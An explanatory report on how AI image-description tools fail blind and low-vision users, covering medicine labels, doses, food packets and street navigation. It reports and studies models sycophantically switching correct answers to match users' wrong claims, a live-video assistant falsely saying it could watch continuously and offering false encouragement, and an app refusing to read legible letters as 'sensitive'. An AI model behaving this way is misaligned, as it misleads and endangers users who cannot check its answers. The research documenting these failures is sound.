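Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or confirm what the user seems to expect. *PENDULUM* (2025) defines it in models that take images as contradicting the visual evidence to match the user's stated belief. Researchers commonly attribute it to training on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. The woman with two boxes of celecoxib risks a sycophantic answer if she says "This is the 200 mg box" and asks for the dose.

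Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on pictures of clocks, tissue samples, mathematical figures and people. They repeated only the questions that a model had answered correctly, this time with the user suggesting a wrong answer. When the user stated the wrong answer plainly, the models switched to it 57.9% of the time on average, ranging from 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 78.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. About 30% of answers changed when the user presented the wrong answer as a belief. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that even gently phrased opinions changed more than 10% of answers in every model tested.

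Models often changed their answers even when they had first answered correctly. When the user made the plain statement after the model's first reply, an average of 51.7% of the answers changed. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues gave models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure, which corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on mathematical figures. The models had apparently interpreted those figures correctly at first, then abandoned that interpretation.

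None of these pictures were product labels, so the rates may not carry over to medicines. But blind people often use description tools in a similar way, to confirm what they already believe about an object. "What strength is printed on this box?" suggests less to the model than "This is the 200 mg box, isn't it?" A sighted person who suggests the wrong answer can look again, but a blind person may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

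### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to reduce the influence of language priors as the model generates its reply, without retraining it. It runs the model on both the real picture and a distorted copy. The scores from the copy should mostly reflect these priors, so subtracting them from the scores for the real picture should leave more of what came from the picture.

In the visual version, software first adds random noise to the picture:

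v\* = √a × v + √(1 − a) × ε

Here *v* is the original image, *v\** the distorted copy, ε random noise and *a* a number between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0.25, the copy consists of half the original signal plus 0.87 times the noise. The model then scores each possible next token twice, with the same question and the same reply so far, and the software combines the scores:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × score from the real image − α × score from the distorted copy

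The setting α controls the strength of the correction. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a common choice is α = 1.

The table continues the hypothetical celecoxib example and treats each number as one token. The box contains 100 mg capsules, and the photograph is blurred.

| Next token | Score, real image | Probability | Score, distorted copy | Contrastive score (α = 1) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
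| 200 | 2.0 | 53.5% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 35.4% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 43.8% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 64.6% |
| 900 | −1.0 | 2.7% | −5.0 | 3.0 | 0% |

Before the correction, "200" is the most likely token. Its score hardly changes when noise hides the label, which suggests that the score comes from the model's expectations. The score for "100" drops by half, which means much of it came from the picture. Doubling the scores from the original picture and subtracting those from the distorted one puts "100" ahead. This is the calculation with α set to 1, which in terms of Bayes' theorem counts the visual evidence twice.

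The last row shows a side effect. The token "900" was never plausible, but its score drops sharply on the distorted copy, so the subtraction boosts it. The method therefore discards any token whose original probability is less than a set fraction of the leading token's, often a tenth. Here "900" has about a twentieth of the probability of "200", so it drops out, and softmax divides the probability between the other two.

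### Whether contrastive decoding works

The invented example assumes that the distorted copy isolates the model's expectations, but in real models the separation is less clean. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that visual contrastive decoding's apparent success on POPE, a test of whether models say that absent objects are present, was misleading. Bendre and colleagues then examined what the method does inside the model and found that it pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong yes answers on POPE further towards yes. The noisy copy still contained much of the information about which objects were present, so subtracting the copy largely cancelled out that information.

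Bendre and colleagues also had three models caption 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object.

| Way of choosing tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw according to probability | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Random draw with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
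| Always the likeliest token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, did best for all three models. The cut-off alone also did better than the full contrastive method. Replacing the contrastive correction in LLaVA-1.5 with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. This is strong evidence that the cut-off, not the subtraction, produced the gains in captioning, at least in these fairly small models.

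Greedy decoding prevents errors caused by randomly drawing an unlikely token, but it does not prevent errors caused by language priors. In the celecoxib example, "200" is the most likely token, so greedy decoding would give the wrong dose every time.

One response is to intervene less often. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, found that applying contrastive decoding at every step can spoil correct descriptions. Their system monitors the attention weights and intervenes only when the pattern resembles those that precede invented objects. They report fewer hallucinations than the usual method produces. Given Bendre and colleagues' results, though, greedy decoding is the more demanding comparison.

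### Looking again, and saying less

Other methods make the model re-examine the picture. Asking a model to double-check often fails because it tends to justify its first answer. The system in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) looks for signs of uncertainty, such as several tokens with similar probabilities or different answers on repeated attempts. It then crops and enlarges parts of the picture that received little attention and asks a narrow question about each crop. In one example, a count of cars in a car park rose from 12 to the correct 21. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the method reduced hallucination rates by 9.8 percentage points and raised accuracy by 4.7 points on a difficult set of questions about whether objects were present.

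Enlarging a crop can recover detail that the encoder lost when it processed the whole photograph, so this approach suits small print. However, it re-examines only claims that look uncertain, so it misses confident mistakes.

Some methods reduce errors partly by shortening the description. Zhao and colleagues used their comparison with the blanked image to penalise tokens that depended little on the picture. On one test of 96 questions, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with hallucinations fell to 44%, compared with 74% or more for other methods, though a single AI model did the grading. On photograph captions the benefit nearly disappeared. The captions became about 6% shorter, and once the researchers allowed for length, they contained 16.0 hallucinated tokens per hundred, compared with 16.2 for a standard search for the most likely reply. The method also roughly doubled the amount of computation.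 Omissions are already a common complaint, so a shorter caption is an improvement for a blind user only if the missing words were false.

Training can also make models more willing to decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) eliminated invented answers to blank images, but the models still invented some answers when they received a real picture of the right kind but not the one the question was about. The trained models also sometimes refused to answer questions about valid pictures.

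App developers may not be able to adopt all of these methods. Contrastive decoding requires the model's score for every candidate token, and Sanogo and Ardiccioni's system also needs the model's attention weights. A developer who runs a downloadable model has access to both. An app that sends photographs to another company's model, as Be My AI does, generally depends on that company to implement these methods.

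No decoding method can recover information that the photograph does not contain. If the expiry date is on an end flap outside the picture, the real image contains no more evidence of it than the distorted copy does. The two sets of scores for possible dates should be nearly the same, so contrastive decoding returns the original guess whatever the value of α. Enlarging the picture does not help either, because the flap is not in it. If blur has made a 1 look like a 2, counting the visual evidence twice makes the wrong dose more likely. To get the right answer, the woman needs another photograph or a source other than the camera, such as a barcode lookup or a pharmacist.

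## Errors in reading labels, doses and documents

The brand name is usually the largest print on a packet, while the dose, cooking time and expiry date are among the smallest. An app that names products well can therefore still get wrong the details people act on. The fullest record of how often this happens in daily life comes from the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who collected participants' photographs and questions along with the app's answers.

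### Two weeks with a test app

The study ran from October to December 2024, and each of its 20 participants (13 blind, 7 with low vision) took part for two weeks. The researchers could not collect usage data from commercial apps, so they built their own, VisionPal, which works much like Seeing AI. After taking a photograph, a participant received a one-sentence description and could ask follow-up questions before filling in a short survey on their satisfaction and trust in the information. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced both the descriptions and the answers.

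Participants made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. They photographed prescriptions, letters, tax documents and food packets.

The researchers compared each description with its photograph. They found that 505 descriptions (91.8%) had no false details, 41 had one and four had more than one. One of those four described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or lighting.

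The follow-up answers were much less accurate. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photograph. The table shows the outcomes for those 549. The last column subtracts the questions about text from the total.

| Outcome | All questions | Questions about text | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 346 | 64 | 282 |
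| Wholly or partly false | 122 | 54 | 68 |
| Abstained | 59 | 28 | 31 |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 549 | 156 | 393 |
| False, as a share of all questions | 22.2% | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| False, as a share of answers given | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.4% |

The table leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photograph, for which the right reply was to decline. The 22.2% therefore excludes anything VisionPal invented in response to them.

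### Why the descriptions were more accurate

The model selects what to mention in a one-sentence opening description, so it can name a tin of soup and stop there. Users usually ask follow-up questions about details the description left out. One participant asked, "How many grams of sugar per serving does this have?" The packet gives that number once, in small type, in a column of similar numbers.

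The scoring also favours descriptions because it does not penalise missing details. "A box of celecoxib capsules on a table" would get full marks without the strength, but if the user asks for the strength, the answer must give the right number to be marked correct.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings also contributes, because raters who dislike "I am unsure" may have taught the models to give a plausible answer instead. The diary data cannot test this idea, and the difference in difficulty would produce a gap even without this effect.

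### How often the text answers were wrong

Questions about text were the most common type and had one of the highest error rates. The published rate of 34.6% divides 54 false answers by all 156 questions, including the 28 that VisionPal declined and the 10 that it ignored or failed to process. A user who has just heard a dose has already got past those outcomes. She needs to know how often an answer is wrong when the app gives one:

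54 false answers / (54 false + 64 true) = 54 / 118 = 45.8%

The published rate is still the right measure of how often a question ends in false information, but a tool can lower it by declining more questions. If VisionPal had declined 100 of the 156 questions and got half of the other 56 wrong, its published error rate would have been 18%, even though its answers would have been slightly less reliable than they actually were.

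The 45.8% figure is imprecise. With 118 answers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 37% to 55%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some participants asked far more questions than others (from six to 65 in total).

One wrong detail was enough for an answer to count as partly false, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the words were wrong. If a reply reads out 30 details and each has a 98% chance of being right, the reply has about a 45% chance of containing an error. But long replies cannot explain most of the errors, because 79 of the 122 false answers across all types of question contained nothing true. The other 43 mixed true and false information.

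The refusals did little to protect users from misreadings. VisionPal declined to read text mostly because it classed the content as sensitive, so it could refuse to read a legible letter. When text was unreadable, it gave confident-sounding answers that could be made up, instead of declining.

Refusals over sensitive content were inconsistent. About one entry in six (91 of 551) contained something sensitive, such as a face or financial details. One participant got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two others received descriptions of their own appearance. Another accidentally bypassed the restriction when his request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there".

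### When one digit is wrong

VisionPal often made mistakes where exact numbers mattered, particularly in cooking instructions and medicine doses. The researchers' examples include a 100 mg dose stated as 200 mg, and wrong temperatures, cooking times and portion sizes.

If a tool reads a 200 mg box of celecoxib as 100 mg, the woman who needs 200 mg would take twice the intended dose, and if it reads a 100 mg box as 200 mg, she would take half. One misread digit can cause either error, even if the rest of the reply is correct.

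Common measures of reading accuracy barely register a wrong digit in a dose. The character error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or added characters divided by the length of the text. On a 300-character label, one wrong digit gives a rate of 0.3%, the same as one wrong letter in "capsules". A listener can often work out a garbled word from the rest of the sentence, but can't tell from the sentence that "take 200 mg" should be "take 100 mg". *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI transcription of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that models' good scores may partly reflect their knowledge of language rather than an ability to read unclear text. Knowledge of language can help a model read "capsules", but it can't help the model determine which of two real strengths is printed on the box.

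Pharmacists face the same problem with transcribed prescriptions. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, point out that a dose of 50 misread as 500 looks exactly like a correct reading to the pharmacist. A pharmacist may know that the dose is unusual or be able to check it against the original, but a blind person alone at home may be unable to do either.

A wrong cooking time is also hard to notice, because 20 minutes and 30 minutes are both believable for a ready meal. The app sometimes left out the cooking time, which is easier to notice because the user will need it when she follows the instructions.

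Errors that don't involve numbers can also be dangerous. One participant asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" VisionPal replied that none was visible, but a friend with him could see it. A false no is a much more serious mistake here because someone may eat the moldy cheese, whereas a false yes only wastes some.

Users discover some misread numbers quickly. When VisionPal misread a participant's seat number on a plane, the participant found out in the confusion of boarding. A wrong dose can be harder to notice because it may have no immediate effect, or one that the user attributes to the illness.

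### High ratings alongside wrong answers

Participants rated the app highly despite its errors. Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5 and average trust was 3.76. Of the 446 entries with a completed survey, 31 received one of the two lowest satisfaction scores and 26 received one of the two lowest trust scores.

The researchers collected these ratings for whole entries but judged accuracy answer by answer, so the two cannot be matched one for one. Still, low ratings were much rarer than the 122 false answers would suggest. Participants could not account for errors they never discovered, and low ratings typically came from those who had discovered a mistake, either by acting on the answer straight away or by asking someone sighted. One participant, for instance, gave a low trust score after the friend saw the mould.

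Trust had also grown since the same team's earlier study of an app built on captioning models, from 2.43 to 3.07 on a four-point scale. Greater trust in the descriptions is reasonable because they had become much more accurate, but it is dangerous if users extend it to answers about small print. One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers after a run of accurate ones.

*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an early analysis of 60 entries from six of the participants. It describes a 72-year-old blind woman who trusted the tool enough to photograph some Tylenol, a paracetamol painkiller, and ask how much she should take. A model can answer from the directions on the packet or from what it learned about paracetamol in training, and she would have no easy way to tell which it had used.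 The right dose may also depend on other medicines she takes, which the photograph does not show.

Another participant wanted help with the ink cartridges in a machine he was setting up, and the instructions he received referred to nonexistent braille labels. He recognised the mistake. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues warn that developers who measure only satisfaction and trust may mislead or harm users.

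### Limits of the diary study

All 20 participants were experienced users of description apps. They may have taken better photographs and recognised more mistakes than beginners would, so beginners could get worse results.

The app's standing instructions were also unusual. They required a single sentence of information likely to be useful to a blind person, and included nothing about doubt, illegible text or retaking a photograph. The researchers kept the descriptions short to encourage questions. A commercial app that reads out a whole label at once would probably make more errors in its opening description and receive fewer questions afterwards. Instructions to admit doubt might reduce the false answers, but the researchers did not compare different instructions.

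The researchers told participants not to base critical decisions solely on the app. Because of this sensible warning, the study provides little evidence of how often wrong answers lead to harm. The warning may also have lowered the trust ratings and discouraged questions about medicines. Participants knew that the researchers would see their photographs, which could have discouraged them from photographing private documents. The study also took place during the American holiday season, when some participants were travelling.

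GPT-4o is more than two years old, and no one appears to have repeated the study with a 2026 model. The study's error rates are best read as results for one model in one simple app.

### Pears, peaches and prescriptions

The survey by Garg and colleagues shows that people rely on these tools for much the same tasks. Of its 86 respondents, 59 said they would usually or almost always use AI alone to read a food label, 39 to read a medicine label, 32 to check for allergens and 23 to check an expiry date.

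Privacy probably explains part of why so many would trust AI with medicines even though several of the tools warn against it. When personal privacy mattered most, 48 respondents preferred to use AI alone, and some said they felt embarrassed discussing personal matters with a stranger. But 46 leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. A medicine label raises both concerns, because anyone who checked the dose would also learn what the medicine was.

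Respondents described mistakes ranging from the absurd to the nearly undetectable. Apps had identified green beans as spark plugs and a pregnancy test as a pen. Someone holding a tin of beans would probably reject "spark plugs" at once. But apps had also identified garlic powder as turmeric, agave nectar as maple syrup and frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. These mistakes match what the user can feel, and mistaking shrimp for chicken could be serious for someone with a shellfish allergy.

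In another case, an app identified tinned pears as tinned peaches. The respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches, and she thought that getting the wrong product would probably have meant an injection of Benadryl, an antihistamine. The mistake she described might only have kept him from eating safe fruit, but identifying peaches as pears would have put him at risk, and the tins are just as hard to tell apart by touch.

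Medicines produced similar errors. One respondent had heard "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet." Another recognised a mistake because the app named a medicine that the respondent had never had. A third became suspicious when the prescriptions seemed to be lasting too long, and called the pharmacy. That delay suggests that the person may have been taking too little for some time. (Respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey also reported harm from AI errors.)

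These accounts show what can go wrong, but they give no error rate. Respondents rated how often they met each type of error on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing information rated highest, at 3.82, and completely invented descriptions lowest, at 2.66. These ratings probably understate how often descriptions are invented, because a user who wants the name of a lipstick shade knows when the description leaves it out, but may take an invented name for the real one.

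### Photographs of medicine packets

Tests of medicine recognition give very different results depending on who takes the photographs. For *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, Bazzari and Bazzari (2024) photographed 20 packages themselves and uploaded the pictures to GPT-4o in July 2024. The model recognised every package and gave the active ingredient even for the five that did not show it. It also recognised all four pictures that the researchers had deliberately blurred. Its written advice averaged 3.55 out of 4 for accuracy, precision and clarity, and the researchers judged none of it directly harmful.

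These results are weak evidence of how well a model reads a dose. The researchers asked what each medicine was, how to use it and what side effects it might have, but not what strength was on the box. A model that recognises the brand can answer all of those questions from what it learned in training, as when it names an active ingredient that isn't printed on the package. It often can't infer the strength this way, because many brands come in several strengths.

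Blind people's own photographs are much less helpful. In *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (2020), Davis and colleagues report that fewer than half of their VizWiz pictures of medicine packets were legible, and that only 5% of the pictures contained enough information to answer the user's question definitively. Often the key information was out of view, or it was unclear what the user wanted to know. Even a tool that read perfectly would have had to decline to answer or ask for another picture in most cases. The photographs were taken before live camera guidance became common, so today's might be better.

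People who cannot read medicine labels also make mistakes without AI. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency that sets accessibility standards, notes that they all too often report accidentally taking the wrong medicine or the wrong amount. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines* (Habibullah, AlHammoud and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian study of 100 braille readers in which braille prescriptions reduced errors in taking medicines from 46.2% to 5%. An imperfect AI tool could therefore be safer than guessing from the shape of the box, but it could be more dangerous if it gives people the confidence to take a medicine they would otherwise have asked about.

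Research has not settled which effect is larger. Habibullah and colleagues searched for studies of ways to help visually impaired people use medicines safely, and only seven of the 2,112 records they found met their criteria. The seven included talking labels and an app that recognises eye-drop bottles, but no general description tool such as Be My AI. The odds of correct identification were 12 times as high with the eye-drop app as without it, but recognising eye-drop bottles is a much narrower task than reading any label in the house. Another review, *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, found that studies of medicine-recognition apps for patients concentrate on how well the software recognises medicines, not on what happens to the people who use it.

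### Later tests on documents

Newer tests confirm that exact details remain difficult, though none uses blind people's photographs of labels. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or covered characters in images of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. Models had to report the characters a person could still recognise and leave gaps for the rest. Existing models, including GPT-4o, often filled the gaps with likely characters. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to follow the rule, and it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points in answering without hallucination. For a blind user, a reading with a marked gap is more useful than a refusal or a guess, because it can give the drug's name and still show that the strength is missing.

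Somil and colleagues tested leading vision-language models on handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. They scored invented drugs separately from misread ones, and counted a blank as a failure if a person could have worked out the entry. A near miss in a safety-critical part of the medicines table earned no credit, while a small misspelling elsewhere lowered the score only slightly. No model came first on every measure, so the best choice depends on which kind of error matters most. Handwriting is harder to read than a printed label, so the scores cannot be used as error rates for medicine boxes.

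A small model running on a phone made few dosing errors in another recent test. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes an app that reads prescriptions without sending them to a company's servers. After its developers switched to a vision-language model in November 2026, the app made dosing errors for three of 51 matched medicines, or six of 72 without a filtering step. These figures are probably optimistic, because they exclude medicines that the app failed to match and because the developers had redesigned the system after studying its mistakes on the same images.

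In one of the three remaining errors, the text recogniser put the dosing lines for both drugs after the second drug's name, so the app could no longer match each drug to its dose. A blind person with a prescription for two medicines could hear every number read correctly and still take one drug at the other's dose.

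## Errors in guidance for walking and crossing streets

Blind people using an AI description tool have much less time to question its output while walking than while reading a medicine label. If they doubt the reading of a label, they can photograph the box again, but on a pavement they may act on a description before they can check it.

### Four kinds of failure

The table gives the main ways in which spoken guidance can fail a walker.

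| Failure | Example | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle | The tool describes a clear pavement and omits the steps down | She walks on at full speed and falls |
| Invented obstacle | The tool warns of a barrier that is not there | She steps round it into the road |
| Wrong direction or distance | The tool puts the kerb ten steps away when it is four | She steps off the kerb unprepared |
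| Correct but late | The tool mentions a bicycle that has already reached her | She has no time to stop |

Users have little reason to suspect a missed obstacle, as with other omissions. An invented obstacle can also cause harm, even though it encourages caution. It can lead users off a safe path, and they may learn to ignore real warnings after repeated false ones.

A small error in direction takes a pedestrian further off course the farther they walk. A pedestrian who crosses a 12-metre road 10 degrees off course reaches the far side about two metres from where they meant to be, possibly outside the marked crossing. Delays also cause errors. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, a reply that takes three seconds describes the view from 3.6 metres back.

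### Live video with eight participants

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at these failures in real buildings. Six blind people and two people with low vision tried ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Their tasks included comparing spice bottles, finding an umbrella in a room, locating a lift and finding a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers accompanied each participant and intervened when safety required it.

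ChatGPT did well when the camera and the object were still. It compared the labels of three chocolate bars and correctly picked the bar with the most cocoa. When glare hid another label, it read the label after prompting the participant to tilt the bar away from the light.

The tool did much worse when the view was changing. It spoke only in reply to questions, even after saying it would keep watching. One participant asked it to tell her when a bottle's main label came into view, then turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. Another had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times. Six of the eight participants asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly told them that it could. This error is dangerous for a walker, who may think the way is clear when the tool is silent only because she has not asked a question.

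Directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear, and all eight participants complained about them. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, although the camera was pointing forward and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. It told another that the lift was behind a wooden door, and when she questioned this, it said it had "assumed it based on typical building layouts". It also told people to turn round when they had already done so.

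Some errors came from ChatGPT agreeing with the user. A participant held two bottles that it had correctly identified as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether the scent was peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and claimed that this was on the label. It also encouraged people it had misdirected with phrases such as "You're almost there!" One participant worried that someone might hear this when about to step off an edge.

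The descriptions were still useful to people who combined them with other information. A woman with some sight in one eye could not make out a building's glass doors, so ChatGPT suggested walking towards the bright area. She found the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in.

The study had eight participants and gave no count of errors, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. None of its tasks involved crossing a street. Newer tools may avoid some of the silences. Google's Guided Vision, released a year after the study, describes the view as it changes. However, a tool that speaks unprompted has more chances to speak at the wrong moment.

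### The same scene, a hundred times

A model can give different answers to the same question about the same picture, so one correct answer does not show that it is reliable. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, measured this variation by asking about each scene 100 times. They kept the camera fixed and changed the number and position of chairs, bags and other objects. They tested six models from the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

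The paper reports 3,400 evaluations, which equals 34 scenes with 100 repeats each. But the researchers used 100 repeats only for the 21 scenes that tested counting, relative distance and whether a seat was free. For the other 13, which tested walking directions, they asked three questions ten times each.

Some models were consistently wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted three chairs correctly every time in one arrangement, but in another it answered "two" all 100 times.

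The position of objects in a picture also affected accuracy. Researchers tested whether GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, could identify the closer of two similar chairs. It was right 97% of the time when the closer chair was on the left, but only 61% when they flipped the picture. In a second pair of pictures, the figures were 81% and 13%. Flipping a picture doesn't change how far away either chair is, so the model was evidently biased towards the left. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on this task.

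In the walking test, the models had to direct a blind person to an empty chair. Two graduate students judged whether each reply identified the right destination, gave a good route and warned of the obstacles. GPT-4o scored 81%, 92% and 84% on these measures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85%, 87% and 82%. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a good route only 13% of the time.

One of GPT-4o's replies warned of a "wet floor" sign that was not in the picture, although the models had been instructed not to invent details. The graders marked the reply wrong on obstacles, as they would have if it had missed a real one, so GPT-4o's 16% failure rate on this measure combines two errors with very different consequences. Invented warnings can also be mistaken for thoroughness. The paper calls inventing the sign a dangerous failure, but later credits GPT-4o with "detailed environmental safety reminders".

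These results come from older models tested on still photographs, so they do not give an error rate for current tools or reflect the motion blur and changing light of a real walk.

### Invented routes through buildings

Newer models made similar mistakes when planning longer routes. In November 2025, *CapNav* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a video tour of a building, a list of places in it and a description of the traveller. It had to decide whether the traveller could get from one place to another, and by what route.

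The researchers examined 1,500 answers from ten model settings. They found 659 invented paths (44%), in which the model joined two places that had no direct connection or got the start or end wrong. Another 418 errors (28%) were invented obstacles, such as a closed door that did not exist. In 191 cases, the model overlooked a gap that was too narrow for the traveller.

If a description tool invents a path, it could direct a blind walker towards a wall. Her cane would stop her from hitting it, but she would no longer know where she was on the route. If the tool invents a closed door, she could give up a good route and take a worse one.

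The 44% figure combines results from stronger and weaker models, so it is not the rate for any one of them. The five traveller profiles were an adult with no motor disability, a wheelchair user and three kinds of robot, and none was blind. The task is also hard for people. Four human testers averaged 61 on the study's overall score, compared with 67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 for GPT-5 Pro.

Reducing one error sometimes increased another. Su and colleagues trained a small model on more examples, which raised its score from 45 to 55 and made it more sensitive to narrow gaps, but it then often reported that passable gaps were blocked.

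Letting models reason before answering raised scores by about seven points but also increased the average response time from 15 seconds to 124. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second would cover about 150 metres in the longer time. That delay is too long for someone approaching a junction, though it is acceptable for someone planning a journey at home.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

Even a fast and accurate instruction can come at a bad time. Before building the timing test in *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation*, Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar (2026) ran a pilot study with ten blind people and professional mobility guides. The blind participants wore chest cameras while the guides directed them over Zoom, using short, frequent cues and avoiding numerical distances. Mobility guides stay silent at intersections as standard practice, because a blind person needs to concentrate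 and listen to the traffic, and even a correct instruction could drown out the sound of a car.

The researchers simulated about 67,000 short walks, using software made mainly for testing self-driving cars. In 79% of them, the right response was to say nothing. They scored timing with F1, which combines the share of a model's instructions that were well timed with the share of necessary instructions it gave. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o, working from single images, scored 0.45. An open model, LLaVA-v1.6, scored 0.79 after training on the simulated walks and 0.67 on videos of real streets.

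The scoring was lenient from a safety standpoint, because an instruction counted as on time if it came within a second of the right moment. The models had to warn of obstacles within 1.5 metres. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second covers that distance in 1.25 seconds, so a warning that came a second late could count as correct and leave her a quarter of a second to react.

Word order matters for the same reason. One of the study's model instructions is "Okay, keep walking straight. Be careful, pedestrian in your front". At 180 words a minute, these ten words take more than three seconds, and the warning comes after the instruction to keep walking. Many blind people listen to faster speech, which shortens the delay.

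In another test, a simulated pedestrian followed the models' instructions along 12 routes. With the best model, the pedestrian reached the destination half the time and had 0.6 collisions a minute. A real pedestrian might do better, because they could use a cane, listen and refuse a bad instruction.

### How many stair warnings are right?

Recall is the share of real hazards that a system reports, and specificity is the share of hazard-free cases in which it raises no false alarm. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues, 2026) gives both measures for eight types of street hazard. The researchers asked five models yes-or-no questions about 4,874 street images from 89 cities and compared the answers with those of human annotators. They aimed to map risky streets in advance, not to guide people as they walk.

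Stairs or a change in ground level appeared in 4.1% of the images. Qwen-VL, one of the two best models, detected them with a recall of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.956. The table shows what these rates would mean for 10,000 images.

| | Stairs present | No stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 371 | 422 | 793 |
| No warning | 39 | 9,168 | 9,207 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Only 371 of the 793 warnings are right, or about 47%. The general formula is:

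share of warnings that are right = (prevalence × recall) / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

For stairs, this gives 0.0371 / (0.0371 + 0.0422) = 0.47. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because images without stairs are so common that even a 4.4% error rate produces many mistakes. In a railway station where 30% of images showed stairs, about 90% of the same model's warnings would be correct. A user who learns how far to trust the tool in one place may therefore trust it too much or too little in another.

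The model also misses the stairs in 39 of the 410 images that show them, nearly one in ten. When it reports no stairs, it is right more than 99% of the time because most images show none. A walker could use the tool for weeks without a problem before meeting a staircase that it misses.

Taking more pictures on the way to a staircase should help, but probably less than it would if errors were independent. In that case, the chance of missing the same stairs in three pictures would be less than one in 1,000 (0.095³). But when Valls and colleagues combined all the images from each 40-metre stretch of street and kept the highest risk score, they eliminated only about a quarter of the dangerous misses. Whatever hides a hazard in one picture often hides it in the next. More pictures also bring more false alarms. Over ten images without stairs, the chance of at least one false warning would be 36%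 if the errors were independent.

Qwen-VL did better on stairs than on most other categories. When an image contained an obstacle in the walking path, it missed the obstacle 47% of the time, and Gemma-4, a newer Google model, missed it 22% of the time. The researchers did not systematically test hazards that were partly hidden or appeared at night or in rain, which may be even harder to detect.

### What each error costs

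Whether a system should warn more readily depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. The table compares the two best models per 10,000 images.

| Hazard and model | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, Qwen-VL | 39 | 422 |
| Stairs, Gemma-4 | 106 | 355 |
| Crossings, Qwen-VL | 185 | 1,439 |
| Crossings, Gemma-4 | 613 | 277 |

For stairs, choosing Qwen-VL over Gemma-4 means 67 fewer misses and 67 more false alarms. This is a good exchange, because a false alarm usually means a pause and a few sweeps of the cane, while a miss could cause a fall. But if most warnings are false, a user may stop slowing down for them, and the model's high recall then protects the user less.

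Which error is more dangerous in detecting street crossings depends on how the user acts on the answer. Valls and colleagues treat a crossing as a hazard, so they count a failure to report one as the dangerous error. But a blind person looking for a place to cross may take "yes" as permission to step into the road. For that person, a false report is more dangerous than a missed crossing, because it could lead them into traffic where drivers don't expect anyone, while a missed crossing means some extra walking.

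By that measure, Gemma-4 is the safer model even though it misses 46% of the crossings. About 72% of the crossings it reports are real, compared with 44% for Qwen-VL. Some of Qwen-VL's false reports may be real crossings beyond the study's limit of about 10 metres. One setting cannot suit both uses, so a tool's setting would need to depend on whether the user wants a warning about roads or a place to cross.

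### Crossing a street

To cross a street, a blind person has to find the crossing, face straight across, judge when the traffic allows her to go, walk straight and find the opposite kerb. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly on recorded images.

A model can misread road markings as a crossing. *OmniAcc* (2025) reports that GPT-4o confidently identified a crossing from two parallel white lines in an image that did not show one. Its output included the caveat that shadows could mimic crossing markings.

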